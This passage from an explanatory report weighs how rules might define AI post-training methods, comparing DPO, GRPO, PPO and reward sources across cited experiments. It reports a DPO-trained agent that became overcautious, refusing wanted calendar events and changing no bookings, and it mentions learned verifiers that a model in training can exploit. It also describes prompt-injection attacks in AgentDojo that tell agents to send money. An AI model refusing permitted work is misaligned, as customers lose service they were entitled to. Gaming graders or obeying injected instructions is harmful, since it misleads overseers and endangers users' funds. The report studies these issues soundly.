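Zhang, Hong and colleagues attribute this agreement to the chain rule of calculus. Any loss that depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of some outputs has a gradient of this form, and *w* is the slope of the loss with respect to each log-probability. Pre-training also has this form, with a weight of +1 on every token of web text. A legal definition that covered "training that adjusts the probability of outputs according to a weight" would therefore cover nearly all language-model training.

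The sign of the weights is no better as a dividing line. SFT uses only positive weights, while DPO and GRPO also use negative ones, so a rule about negative weights would put the company's two stages in the same category. A developer could also drop GRPO's baseline and use the raw rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 as weights. The training would then be supervised fine-tuning on the model's own two right answers, which is called rejection sampling fine-tuning.

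### The Unified Policy Gradient Estimator

The simple sum leaves out PPO's ratio and its clipping. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, included both in what they call the Unified Policy Gradient Estimator:

gradient = stabilisation mask × (1 ÷ reference policy) × advantage estimate × ∇π(o)

The likelihood gradient, ∇π(o), is the same in every method. The advantage estimate is positive for outputs to encourage and negative for outputs to discourage. The reference policy's probability rescales the update, and the mask turns it off for some tokens, as clipping does.

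If the reference policy is the current model, dividing ∇π(o) by π(o) gives ∇ log π(o), and the formula reduces to the simple sum. If the reference policy is the older model that produced the answers, the division gives the ratio r times ∇ log π(o). A token with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.1 then has a weight of 1.1. At a ratio of 1.3, the mask sets its weight to 0.

Lv and colleagues worked out these components for a range of methods, including some that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, but their table has no row for DPO. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) added one in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*. The main rows of the combined table are as follows.

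| Method | Reference policy | Advantage estimate | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Current model | 1 | None |
| REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method | Current model | +1 or −1 | None |
| PPO | Model that produced the answers | Estimate from the value model | Clipping |
| GRPO | Model that produced the answers | Reward standardised within the group | Clipping |
| SRFT, on stored demonstrations | Fixed at 1 | Reward standardised within a group that includes the demonstrations | None |
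| DPO | Current model | ±β × σ(−z) | None |

"Reference policy" is an awkward term here because it can also mean the frozen model from which DPO and the KL penalty measure drift. In DPO's row, that model is inside the advantage estimate. A declaration that uses the term would need to define it.

Lv and colleagues argue that all these methods serve one objective, a high expected reward together with closeness to a set of demonstrations, and so can be combined in a single run. They tested this with Hybrid Post-Training, in which the model attempts each question eight times. If enough attempts are right, the program applies a reinforcement learning update closely related to GRPO. Otherwise, it applies SFT on a stored solution. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the method averaged 52.7% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for SFT alone, 43.1% for GRPO alone and 46.5%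 for SFT followed by GRPO.

The comparison supports the claim that the updates are compatible, at least in mathematics, but it also creates a problem for a declaration form with one box per method. The update rule changes between questions, and the proportion of each rule changes during the run. When Yan, Schwing and Wang repeated the training, the share of stored solutions fell to about 2% by the end. "SFT" and "reinforcement learning" would both be accurate entries, but neither would show how much of each the developer had used.

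Yan, Schwing and Wang split the DPO update into two parts. They had only 128 worked solutions and a much larger set of mathematics questions with answers but no solutions. They trained with GRPO on the larger set and with DPO on the 128, pairing each stored solution, as the preferred output, with a fresh attempt by the model. The part of the DPO update that makes the stored solution more likely is SFT with a varying weight, and the part that makes the model's attempt less likely is equivalent to REINFORCE with a negative reward. In a second version, they replaced the latter part with GRPO using negative advantages. They report that both versions outperformed the methods they compared them with. Developers could thus get much the same training signal from code that an inspector would recognise as DPO or from code that an inspector would recognise as GRPO plus SFT.

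### What the shared form leaves out

The formulas apply to outputs that already exist. A right answer to the train question gets a weight of +1 under SFT whether a teacher or the model wrote it. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the source matters to the theory. Nobody usually knows how probable a stored demonstration was when its author wrote it, so methods such as SRFT set the reference policy to 1. That choice assumes the demonstrations cover the possible answers evenly, which real datasets are far too small to do. The claim that every method pushes in a useful direction therefore depends on having enough data of the right kind.

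The methods also differ in the extra models they need. Unlike GRPO, PPO needs a value model. DPO needs a frozen reference model to compute its loss, while GRPO needs one only for its optional KL penalty. Lv and colleagues note that later work has often removed or modified this penalty. They show that it fits the unified formula as a deduction from the advantage, but including it can still change the resulting model. Zhang, Hong and colleagues report that GRPO is sensitive to both the KL setting and the clipping threshold, and can become unstable.

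Updates with the same form can also differ greatly in size. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of a whole reply, while GRPO averages over tokens. In Yan, Schwing and Wang's experiments, with reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens, the DPO gradient was between 10 and 100 and the GRPO gradient was less than 0.1. A declared β can also be misleading, because lowering it usually weakens the update for short replies but can strengthen it for long ones. If the log-ratios of a pair differ by 100, which is possible in long texts, β = 0.1 gives z = 10 and a weight of about 0.0000045. Lowering β to 0.01 gives z = 1 and a weight of about 0.0027, nearly 600 times as large.

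Some of the equivalences are only approximate. PPO's clipped and unclipped objectives have the same slope before the model moves but diverge as it moves, and Lv and colleagues present the mask as an approximation. *S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives SFT as GRPO with a group of one answer, using an approximation that holds only for small changes. It also has to set the advantage equal to the reward, because a group of one has no spread and GRPO's usual formula would leave the model nothing to learn from.

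Citing earlier work, Zhang, Hong and colleagues also argue that DPO may miss the best solution to the objective it shares with RLHF because of a flaw in the preference model in step 3 of the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues had claimed no loss of generality. Both positions are compatible with the algebra above, because two methods with the same gradient form won't necessarily produce the same model.

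### One update rule under several labels

The update rules don't correspond to the four names for kinds of post-training. Schulman and colleagues built PPO for robots and games, where a system acts over many steps. Developers have since used it, with the same clipping formula, for RLHF, RLVR and agentic training. Lv and colleagues call it a pivotal technique for RLVR.

GRPO has moved in a similar way. It began in mathematics, and in *DeepSeekMath* the reward came from a trained model that scored the reasoning, not from an answer key. The same paper compares several training methods by data source, reward and update rule. It lists GRPO's reward as a model and DPO's as a rule, because the researchers chose the better answer in each DPO pair by correctness. In that paper, then, DPO did not depend on human preferences, and GRPO did not depend on automatic checks.

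Researchers also train agents with GRPO, as in ToRL. The title of *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) indicates that GRPO is used to train search agents. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites two variants of GRPO, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for training agents and Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for long agentic tasks.

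The same rule works for the bug-repair task because the sandbox's replies add nothing to the gradient. The record of an attempt contains both the model's text and these replies, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and those of the replies. Once the model has made a request, the probability of the reply doesn't depend on the model's weights. The gradient is therefore the same sum over the model's own tokens, with earlier replies included in the context for each token. Four repair attempts that earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 from the unit tests have the same GRPO weights as four answers about a train with the same rewards.

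As a result, papers label GRPO inconsistently. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) calls it an RLHF method, while Yan, Schwing and Wang call it an RLVR method. Yan, Tang and colleagues include it under preference-based reinforcement learning, although their own reward is a language model's score of how closely an answer matches a known one in meaning.

### What an inspector can infer from the name

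The algorithm named in a declaration indicates what an inspector should expect to find. For standard DPO, that is stored pairs of outputs, a frozen copy of the model and no value model. For PPO, it is a value model and a program that generates attempts. For GRPO, it is several attempts for each prompt and no value model. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computing. At 64 answers to each of 144,000 questions, one pass through the *DeepSeekMath* questions would take about 9.2 million answers. An inspector could compare such a figure with the facility's records to see whether it fits the declared method.

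The name PPO, GRPO or DPO doesn't show what a model was trained to do, where the reward came from or how many turns each attempt had. Even standard DPO could train on pairs of complete bug-repair attempts, with the successful one marked as better, because its loss needs only the log-probabilities of two outputs.

Names can also be too narrow, because a small change to a formula often gets a new name. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, on the grounds that it favours questions of some difficulties over others. Four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 then have weights of ±0.5 instead of ±1. CISPO changes the mask, and GSPO calculates the ratio for a whole answer instead of for each token. If an approved list contained only "GRPO", its administrators would have to decide whether each of these variants counted as GRPO, even though none of the changes affects what the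 model practises.

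## Where the training examples come from

DPO and GRPO change the weights in similar ways but get their examples differently. The company's DPO stage starts with a finished file of reply pairs. Its GRPO stage starts with only bug reports, repositories and tests, and the repair attempts don't exist until the model makes them. A rule could therefore define reinforcement learning as learning from attempts the model makes during training, which would exclude training on a fixed dataset.

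### Why fresh attempts matter

Suppose the worse reply in most of the company's pairs is rude. DPO soon teaches the model to be polite, but the model may also pick up a new fault, such as promising refunds the company doesn't offer. If no reply in the file contains that promise, no pair trains the model against it. In online training, where the model produces outputs during the run, the fault would show up in the next batch and whoever scores the replies could mark it down.

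Fresh attempts also let a model discover approaches that aren't in the data. Because the model picks tokens by probability, it occasionally tries something unusual, such as reading a repository's change history before editing a file. If that attempt passes the tests, the model tries the approach more often and gets more practice at it. This is called exploration. DPO on a fixed file can't test an approach that the file doesn't contain. Some online methods encourage exploration deliberately. The online method in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) adds a term to its objective that pushes the model towards unfamiliar outputs, but it needs extra computing to collect new preference data throughout the run.

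Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculated how large the advantage of training on the current model's replies could be. They analysed a simple form of online DPO. The current model writes two replies to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and a DPO update follows each batch. The results depend on coverage, *C*, which is large when the starting model rarely produces the kinds of reply that the ideal model would give. To get within an error ε of the ideal model, a method that learns only from the starting model's replies needs, in the worst case, a number of pairs proportional to *C* × 1/ε². Online DPO needs a number proportional to *C* × ln(1/ε).

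For an error of 0.1, the two expressions give 100 *C* and about 2.3 *C*. For an error of 0.01, they give 10,000 *C* and about 4.6 *C*. The second expression gives smaller values because the model writes better replies after the first round, so the next comparisons are between stronger candidates and give more information.

These figures omit constant factors, and the proof assumes a judge whose choices follow the true preferences and a model much simpler than a real language model. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampling plan that a developer can work out before training and that reaches the target in two rounds. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having informative pairs, and continual fresh sampling is one way to get them.

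Experiments mostly favour online training, though researchers disagree about why. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, reports a clear advantage for online methods but finds that neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data convincingly explains it alone. Models trained offline became good at telling which of two replies was better but were worse at writing good replies, which coverage does not easily explain.

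In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of a method that trains a model to imitate correct answers. One uses answers the model wrote before the run, and the other uses answers from the current model. They performed about equally early in training, but the version with fresh answers did better later. That makes sense, because at first the model has hardly changed from the one that wrote the stored answers.

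*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares more methods on a small mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. Across five benchmarks, the average score was 23.2 for DPO on stored data, 28.7 for PPO and 32.0 for GRPO. But a modified form of supervised fine-tuning that the paper introduces scored 35.4, also on stored data. Training on fresh attempts usually helps, but a regulator couldn't assume that training on stored data produces a weaker model.

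### Methods between a fixed file and fresh attempts

Training examples can come from a file that never changes, a new set of attempts at every step, or something in between. The table lists seven methods, starting with those that use only stored examples.

| Method | Who writes the outputs | Who scores them | When new outputs arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human examples | People | People, by choosing good examples | Never |
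| DPO on stored pairs | People, other models, or the same model before the run | People, another model or a check, before the run | Never |
| DPO in rounds | The model at the start of each round, sometimes alongside an expert | People, another model or a check, between rounds | Once per round |
| Online DPO | The current model | Usually another model | Every batch |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model or the current model | A check or a reward model, which decides what to keep | Once, every round or every batch |
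| On-policy distillation | The current model | A teacher model, token by token | Every batch |
| GRPO | The current model | A check or a reward model | Every batch |

The outputs used for DPO on stored pairs can come from different sources. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the source as a setting to tune. Some runs use pairs from an existing dataset, while others keep the dataset's prompts but replace both replies with ones the model wrote before training. The DPO code is the same in both cases. The paper calls the first arrangement "offline" and the second "off-policy", whereas *DeepSeekMath* calls the second "offline". Two careful developers could therefore use different terms for the same file in their declarations.

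Online DPO usually needs an automatic judge because people can't compare replies fast enough to keep up with training. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI judge's verdicts can make the model overfit to that judge's quirks. They add in a footnote that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partly online, since the data arrive in batches after each update.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. In the company's case, the model might attempt each bug ten times. The program would discard every attempt that failed the tests and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest, so the model would learn from trial and error with an update rule meant for human demonstrations. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024) expands the abbreviation RFT as "rejection sampling fine-tuning", while *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills et al., 2024)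 expands it as "reinforced fine-tuning". A clerk sorting declarations by wording could easily file the first under supervised fine-tuning and the second under reinforcement learning.

In on-policy distillation, the model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model supplies probabilities for each token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The model learns from its own attempts, but training does not require a reward for the answer as a whole.

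A related method has no separate teacher. The model writes several answers, a program picks the one with the highest reward, and the model learns to imitate it. *LaViDa-R1* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined this with GRPO on a model that handles text and images. Both methods used the same answers, and the program averaged the weights they assigned to each answer. The same run also included ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a stored dataset.

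Li and colleagues also handled questions that the model always got wrong, which give GRPO no training signal. Their model can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, so the program placed the correct answer at the end and had the model write reasoning that led up to it. The program then added this output to the group with the model's ordinary attempts. It is hard to say whether this counts as the model's own attempt, since the model wrote the reasoning but the program supplied the answer.

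### Where "offline" stops being true

Song and colleagues call their version of DPO in rounds "iterative offline learning". Each round is offline because its pairs are complete before the weights change. But the run as a whole stops being offline when the second round begins, because it then learns from some outputs of a model trained in the first round.

An inspector could ask whether the run learns from any output that its own updated weights produced. Online DPO, on-policy distillation and GRPO do, but SFT on human examples and DPO on stored pairs do not. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is offline if it makes a single pass over the starting model's successes, but not if it makes a second pass over new successes from the updated model.

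The test needs a definition of a run. If the company trains for one round in March and another in June, one honest employee might count a single run that isn't offline, and another might count two offline runs. There is also no natural number of rounds at which a run stops being offline. Two rounds of DPO may be closer in effect to training on a fixed file than to GRPO, which may collect new attempts thousands of times. Even PPO isn't perfectly on-policy, since it reuses each batch of attempts for several updates.

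### Preference training on tool use in 2024

Imitation and preference optimization are also used outside chat. Song and colleagues used both to train agents for three simulated settings: a shopping website, school science experiments and household chores. An expert's successful attempt took about 5 turns on the website, 14 in the experiments and 10 in the chores.

Training started with the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, which was fine-tuned on the expert attempts. The model then tried each training task once. When it did worse than the expert, the program paired the two attempts and marked the expert's as better. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the cycle could then repeat. No person compared the attempts, because the reward came from the simulated environment.

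| Average reward (out of 100) | Shopping | Science, new variations | Chores, new variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert attempts | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, then rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| SFT, then PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then DPO on trajectory pairs | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

DPO gave the best result in all three settings. PPO, which is clearly reinforcement learning, made the model much worse at the chores. Song and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability, particularly where the only reward is success or failure. This was one experiment with a small, now old model, so it doesn't show that DPO is generally better for training agents. Repeating the cycle stopped helping after two rounds in shopping and science and after one in the chores. Song and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of tasks and expert attempts, which limited the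 variety of pairs the program could build.

Another experiment on the shopping task used no expert attempts. The untrained model scored 17.9, and DPO on pairs of its own attempts lowered this to 12.5. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead raised the score to 48.4, and adding DPO afterwards brought it to 51.2. So a model can learn much of a multi-turn task by imitating its own lucky successes.

Putta and colleagues trained an agent on the live restaurant booking website OpenTable, where a task took about 14 steps. They avoided online reinforcement learning because an agent that learns by trial and error on real websites can make serious mistakes. They collected attempts for training with tree search, which tries several actions on a page and explores further from the promising ones. Another AI model, GPT-4V, judged from the final screen whether the booking had succeeded, and the agent's original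 model ranked the individual actions. They then trained the agent with DPO on pairs of better and worse actions.

The starting model, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, completed 18.6% of its bookings. Imitating 600 successful attempts raised this to 67.2%. DPO on whole trajectories reached 71.8%, and the full method, which uses pairs from individual steps, reached 81.7%. Adding search during use brought the rate to 95.4%. Roughly three quarters of the improvement from training therefore came from imitation, which a form might list only as supervised fine-tuning.

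In a simulated shop, Putta and colleagues found that their DPO-trained agent almost always chose from the first page of results and rarely clicked through to the next. Tree search supplied some of the exploration the agent lacked, so exploration can come from the way developers collect data, whatever the update rule.

Agent Q describes DPO as offline reinforcement learning, although one of its authors, Rafailov, had led the paper that presented DPO as a method without reinforcement learning. By 2026, DPO on agent trajectories had become textbook material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler version without tree search. The model attempts each task several times, a program pairs the best attempt with the worst, DPO updates the weights, and the new model starts the next round.

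### Policy-Verified Self-Training

In the October 2026 preprint *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used the same verified signal for imitation and for preference optimization. The signal comes from a gate, a safety program that checks each action an agent tries to take and blocks those that break a written policy. In banking, for example, the gate blocks a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account history. Companies normally use a gate only while an agent is working, but Yu used its verdicts as training data.

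The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools while reading material that may contain an attacker's instructions, such as an email telling it to send money to a stranger. Yu used the banking, travel and office-work tasks and held back about 30% of the users' requests for testing. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, made 2,351 attempts at the rest, some of which included an attack. Each attempt received one score for whether it completed the user's task and another for how many of its actions the gate would have blocked.

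The training had two stages.

1. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 158 attempts that completed the task without a forbidden action.
2. In DPO, the model learned from 113 pairs. The better trajectory in each pair was a success with no forbidden action. The worse one was an attempt at the same task that broke the policy, and Yu cut it off just after the turn with the forbidden action so that the penalty would fall near the mistake.

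The model made all the attempts before training, and Yu calls both methods offline. The two scores also combine into one reward, the task score minus a penalty for each forbidden action. Yu didn't train on this number directly but notes that an online method could. The company could therefore use the same tasks, tools and gate with GRPO, changing only the update rule and when the model makes the attempts.

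The results below are for the held-back requests, with an attack present and the gate switched off.

| Model | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Attempts with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.5% | 12.4% | 37.2% |
| After fine-tuning on compliant successes | 40.2% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| After DPO on pairs chosen with the gate | 39.9% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| After DPO with failures that broke no rule | 41.0% | 6.5% | 31.9% |

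The last row is a control that used the same kind of successful attempts and the same DPO settings, but its bad examples were failures with no forbidden action. The model did not become more compliant, so the improvement depended on the gate's verdicts. In another comparison, Yu chose the bad examples by whether the attack had succeeded. This stopped attacks equally well but left forbidden actions in 22.0% of attempts, because an agent can break the policy even when the attack fails.

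Some of the learning carried over to new kinds of work. A model trained only on banking and travel tasks took forbidden actions in 16.7% of its attempts at office tasks, down from 34.8% before training. With just 28 pairs, DPO cut the rate from 29.5% to 17.3%. The fine-tuning stage took about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaty's reporting limit of 10²² FLOP.

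But some of the improvement came from the model doing less. On travel tasks, completion fell from 33.3% to 16.7% after DPO, and the agent stopped creating calendar events even when the user wanted them. In a separate test with an airline's customer-service rules, a DPO-trained agent changed no bookings in 60 conversations, so it broke no rules but failed many customers. The experiment shows that imitation and DPO can substantially change how a model acts over several turns, but it is weaker evidence that they make a model a more capable agent. Yu also tested only one family of models and used the same program to label the training data and to measure compliance.

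### Two possible wordings

A rule that restricted "reinforcement learning" on multi-turn tasks would probably miss Yu's recipe, because a developer could accurately declare it as supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It would also miss the version of Song and colleagues' shopping agent that learned by imitating its own successes. Whether it covered Agent Q would depend on whether the reader accepted that paper's description of DPO.

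Some developers don't name their training method. *Atria Dawn* (2026) introduces an agentic model with 744 billion weights. Its training overview describes real software environments, tool use, outside checks on the results and the removal of bad trajectories, but gives no update rule. A reader can tell that the training was agentic, but not whether it used reinforcement learning or imitation.

A rule that restricted "learning from the model's own attempts" would cover all of these agents, but it would also cover much ordinary preference training. RLHF has always worked this way, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes the original RLHF from DPO by its training on samples from the current model. Online DPO on chat replies would also count, and the company's customer-service stage might as well, if the replies in its file came from an earlier version of the same model.

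If the rule covered only attempts that the model makes after the run starts changing its weights, it would no longer cover the customer-service stage. It would still cover RLHF and online DPO for polite conversation. But it would not cover Yu's training on banking tools, because the model finished all 2,351 attempts before its weights changed.

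## Where the reward comes from

A regulator could ask where the score comes from instead of who writes the attempts. Engineers usually tell RLHF and RLVR apart this way, since RLHF uses a learned model of people's preferences and RLVR uses a check that anyone can rerun. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) presents these as the two typical approaches to post-training. But developers now use many rewards that fit neither description.

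### One question scored two ways

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 20,000 medical questions for *Rubrics as Rewards*. One asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

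Suppose a model answers the same question twice. Answer A is one sentence that recommends about 150 mEq. Answer B explains how serious the condition is, works through the formula with the patient's data, and recommends all 780 mEq.

For RLVR, a program would extract the dose from each answer and compare it with the key. Answer A would earn 1 and answer B would earn 0. The developer has to decide how far from 150 a dose may be and still count as correct, but after that, any inspector with the answers, the key and the program will get the same scores.

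For RLHF, a reward model would give each answer a single number. Developers train it by reducing the loss −log σ(R(w) − R(l)), where R(w) is the score of the preferred answer and R(l) the score of the other. This loss uses the same assumption about human choices as the derivation of DPO. If the raters tended to like thorough answers, the reward model might give 0.4 to answer A and 1.6 to answer B. Those scores would imply a probability of σ(1.2), or about 77%, that a person prefers B.

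In a GRPO group containing only these two answers, the check's scores give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. The reward model's scores reverse these advantages, so the same training program would make B more likely and A less likely. Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models tend to overfit to superficial features, such as length and formatting, and to the biases of the people who compared the replies.

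An inspector who has the reward model's weights can rerun it and get 0.4 and 1.6 again. But the inspector can't tell whether 1.6 is correct, because it predicts people's preferences and can only be tested by collecting new comparisons. With the answer key, a doctor can say whether 150 is a sound dose, and that determines the scores.

### How strict the checks are

The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the checks used to reward DeepSeek's R1 during training. A program verified solutions to mathematics problems and ran the model's code on test cases from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. One reproduction of R1 rewarded the model for using the required format as well as for correct answers.

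Programs that compare mathematical answers often reject correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that the rule-based verifiers it tested marked 14% of correct answers wrong on average. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example where the key was −4ni and the model wrote −4in. The widely used tool math-verify treated them as different because of the order of the symbols and the way the *i* was typed. Sometimes there isn't a single right verdict, and *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) points out that whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π can depend on the question and the marking standard.

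Many developers therefore use a language model to compare the answer with the reference. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on answers where math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, keeping the 168 on which two human annotators gave the same verdict. Math-verify matched the humans in 5.95% of these cases, o3 in 94.05%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 95.24%. The test included only disputed cases, so these percentages don't measure the graders' overall accuracy.

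The researchers then trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO and three graders. They used one dataset with mostly short numerical answers from mathematics competitions and another, their own Principia Collection, with answers such as equations, matrices and sets. The table shows the average score across mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Grader during training | Short numerical answers | Complex mathematical answers |
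|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| math-verify, a program | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier, a small trained model | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of grader hardly mattered for short answers, but for complex answers it mattered more than anything else the researchers varied in the recipe. The general-verifier had agreed with humans on 83% of the disputed cases, but training with it made the model worse.

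The best result also depended on reference answers that no person had written. GPT-OSS-120B answered each Principia question eight times, and the researchers kept an answer as the reference if at least five attempts agreed. The same model judged whether the attempts agreed and later graded the trained model's answers. Most engineers would still call this RLVR. The trained model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition also rose from 10.21 to 23.96, so it had learned more than which answers its grader tended to accept.

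### Rewards between a preference and a check

The table lists five common cases between a reward model trained on human preferences and a fixed check.

| Source of the reward | What an outsider can check | Who could check it | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model compares the answer with a reference solution | The reference, and the comparison if the same model is available | A specialist in the subject | Whether two differently written answers are equivalent |
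| Unit tests written by a model | The test results, exactly | Any programmer | Whether the tests cover the task |
| A model grades the answer against a rubric | The criteria and their weights | A specialist in the subject | Whether the answer meets each criterion |
| AI feedback guided by written principles | The text of the principles | Any reader | Which reply follows the principles better |
| A verifier combined with a preference score | The verifier's part and the formula for combining the two | An engineer with the training code | The preference part |

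**Reference solutions.** A specialist can settle most disputes by working through the two answers. The grader is the weak point. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a model-based verifier recognised 92% of correct answers on one dataset, compared with 84% for a rule-based one. But verifiers fine-tuned to be more accurate became vulnerable to answers that exploited their mistakes.

**Model-written tests.** Suppose a model writes tests for a function that returns the median of a list, and every test uses a list with an odd number of entries. A function that mishandles even-length lists would pass these tests on any computer, so the score is reproducible but a poor measure of the task. A programmer could find the gap by reading the tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks in eight tiers, from programs that verify formal proofs at the top to a model's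 own judgement at the bottom. Executable tests are in the second tier, but the survey discusses small, learned Python verifiers under the fifth, along with other learned rewards that a model in training can exploit.

**Rubrics.** A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The bicarbonate question has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3: two essential (1.0 each), three important (0.7 each), one optional (0.3) and one covering a mistake to avoid (0.9). Answer A meets only the essential criterion on the dose, so it scores 1.0 ÷ 5.3, or 0.19. Answer B meets the criteria on the formula, the patient's data and the severity of his condition, so it scores 2.0 ÷ 5.3, or 0.38.

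The rubric therefore ranks the wrong dose above the right one, as the reward model did, but a doctor could see why and change the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. There is no fixed number of criteria at which training stops being verifiable.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini graded them. The trained models then answered 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

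| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, with one overall grade for each answer | 23.9% |
| GRPO, with a grade from comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, with rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| GRPO, with rubrics written by a model that saw the reference answers | 35.9% |

In the rubric rows, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark. This worked better overall than adding up the weights, but it makes the score harder to audit. Because gpt-4o-mini also graded the final test, some of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly. The researchers therefore also trained on science rubrics and tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with a fixed answer key. On this stricter test, rubrics improved on a single overall grade by up to 7% in relative terms,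 compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

The grader can matter as much as the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical and science rubrics with five different graders. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench. Training raised this to 0.296 with the worst grader and 0.339 with the best, a gain more than twice as large. On GPQA-Diamond, the results ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. A declaration of "rubric rewards" would not show which grader was used.

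GPT-OSS-120B was the best grader in the mathematics experiment, where it judged whether two formulas were equal, but it did badly at grading medical advice. After a model was trained with it as the grader, 97% of that model's answers hit a 4,000-character limit, up from about 4% before training. The trained model scored 0.208 on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, below the untrained model's 0.266, and the cut-off answers may explain part of the drop.

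Using several graders can help. Liu and colleagues found that averaging two graders gave a result between those of the two alone, but leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most gave a better result (0.347) than any single grader. A full declaration of this recipe would have to list both graders and the rule for handling disagreements.

Rubric training is also cheap to try. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run on 402 prompts, split between training and validation, in which grading cost about $12. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. The paper describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable, and an inspector would find much the same. Ding and colleagues add that developers who release research agents typically publish the model and the training data, but not a reward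 specification that others could run.

**Written principles.** In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the people who compare replies. The model compares two replies using a written principle, such as "choose the reply that is more honest about what it doesn't know", and its choices train a reward model as human choices would. Any reader can judge whether the principle is reasonable. An inspector with the same model could repeat the comparisons, which nobody can do with InstructGPT's 40 contractors. But one principle has to cover thousands of prompts, so much more depends on the model's choices than with a rubric written for a single question.

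Aggarwal and colleagues first train a grader with verifiable rewards (RLVR), then use its comparisons of several answers to train a second model. The second model therefore learns from a learned judge, as in RLHF. They use the method for mathematics and for open-ended instructions with no answer key.

**Combined scores.** A developer could give 1 for a correct answer and add 0.1 times a style score from a reward model. Even with this small weight, style can determine the whole update under GRPO. Suppose all four answers to the train question are right, and their style scores are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The total rewards are 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.02. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation of 0.005, the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so style alone determines the update, as strongly as if its weight were 1.

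The same happens when all four answers are wrong. As the model improves, it gets more questions completely right, so a growing share of the updates may depend only on the preference score. With Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, the advantages would be ±0.005. "Verifiable reward with a small style bonus" would be accurate in both cases, although the bonus has a much larger effect with the division. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 also mix types of reward.

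### A survey with the opposite labels

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) follows common usage by using the name RLVR only for training with deterministic checks, such as exact matches and unit tests.

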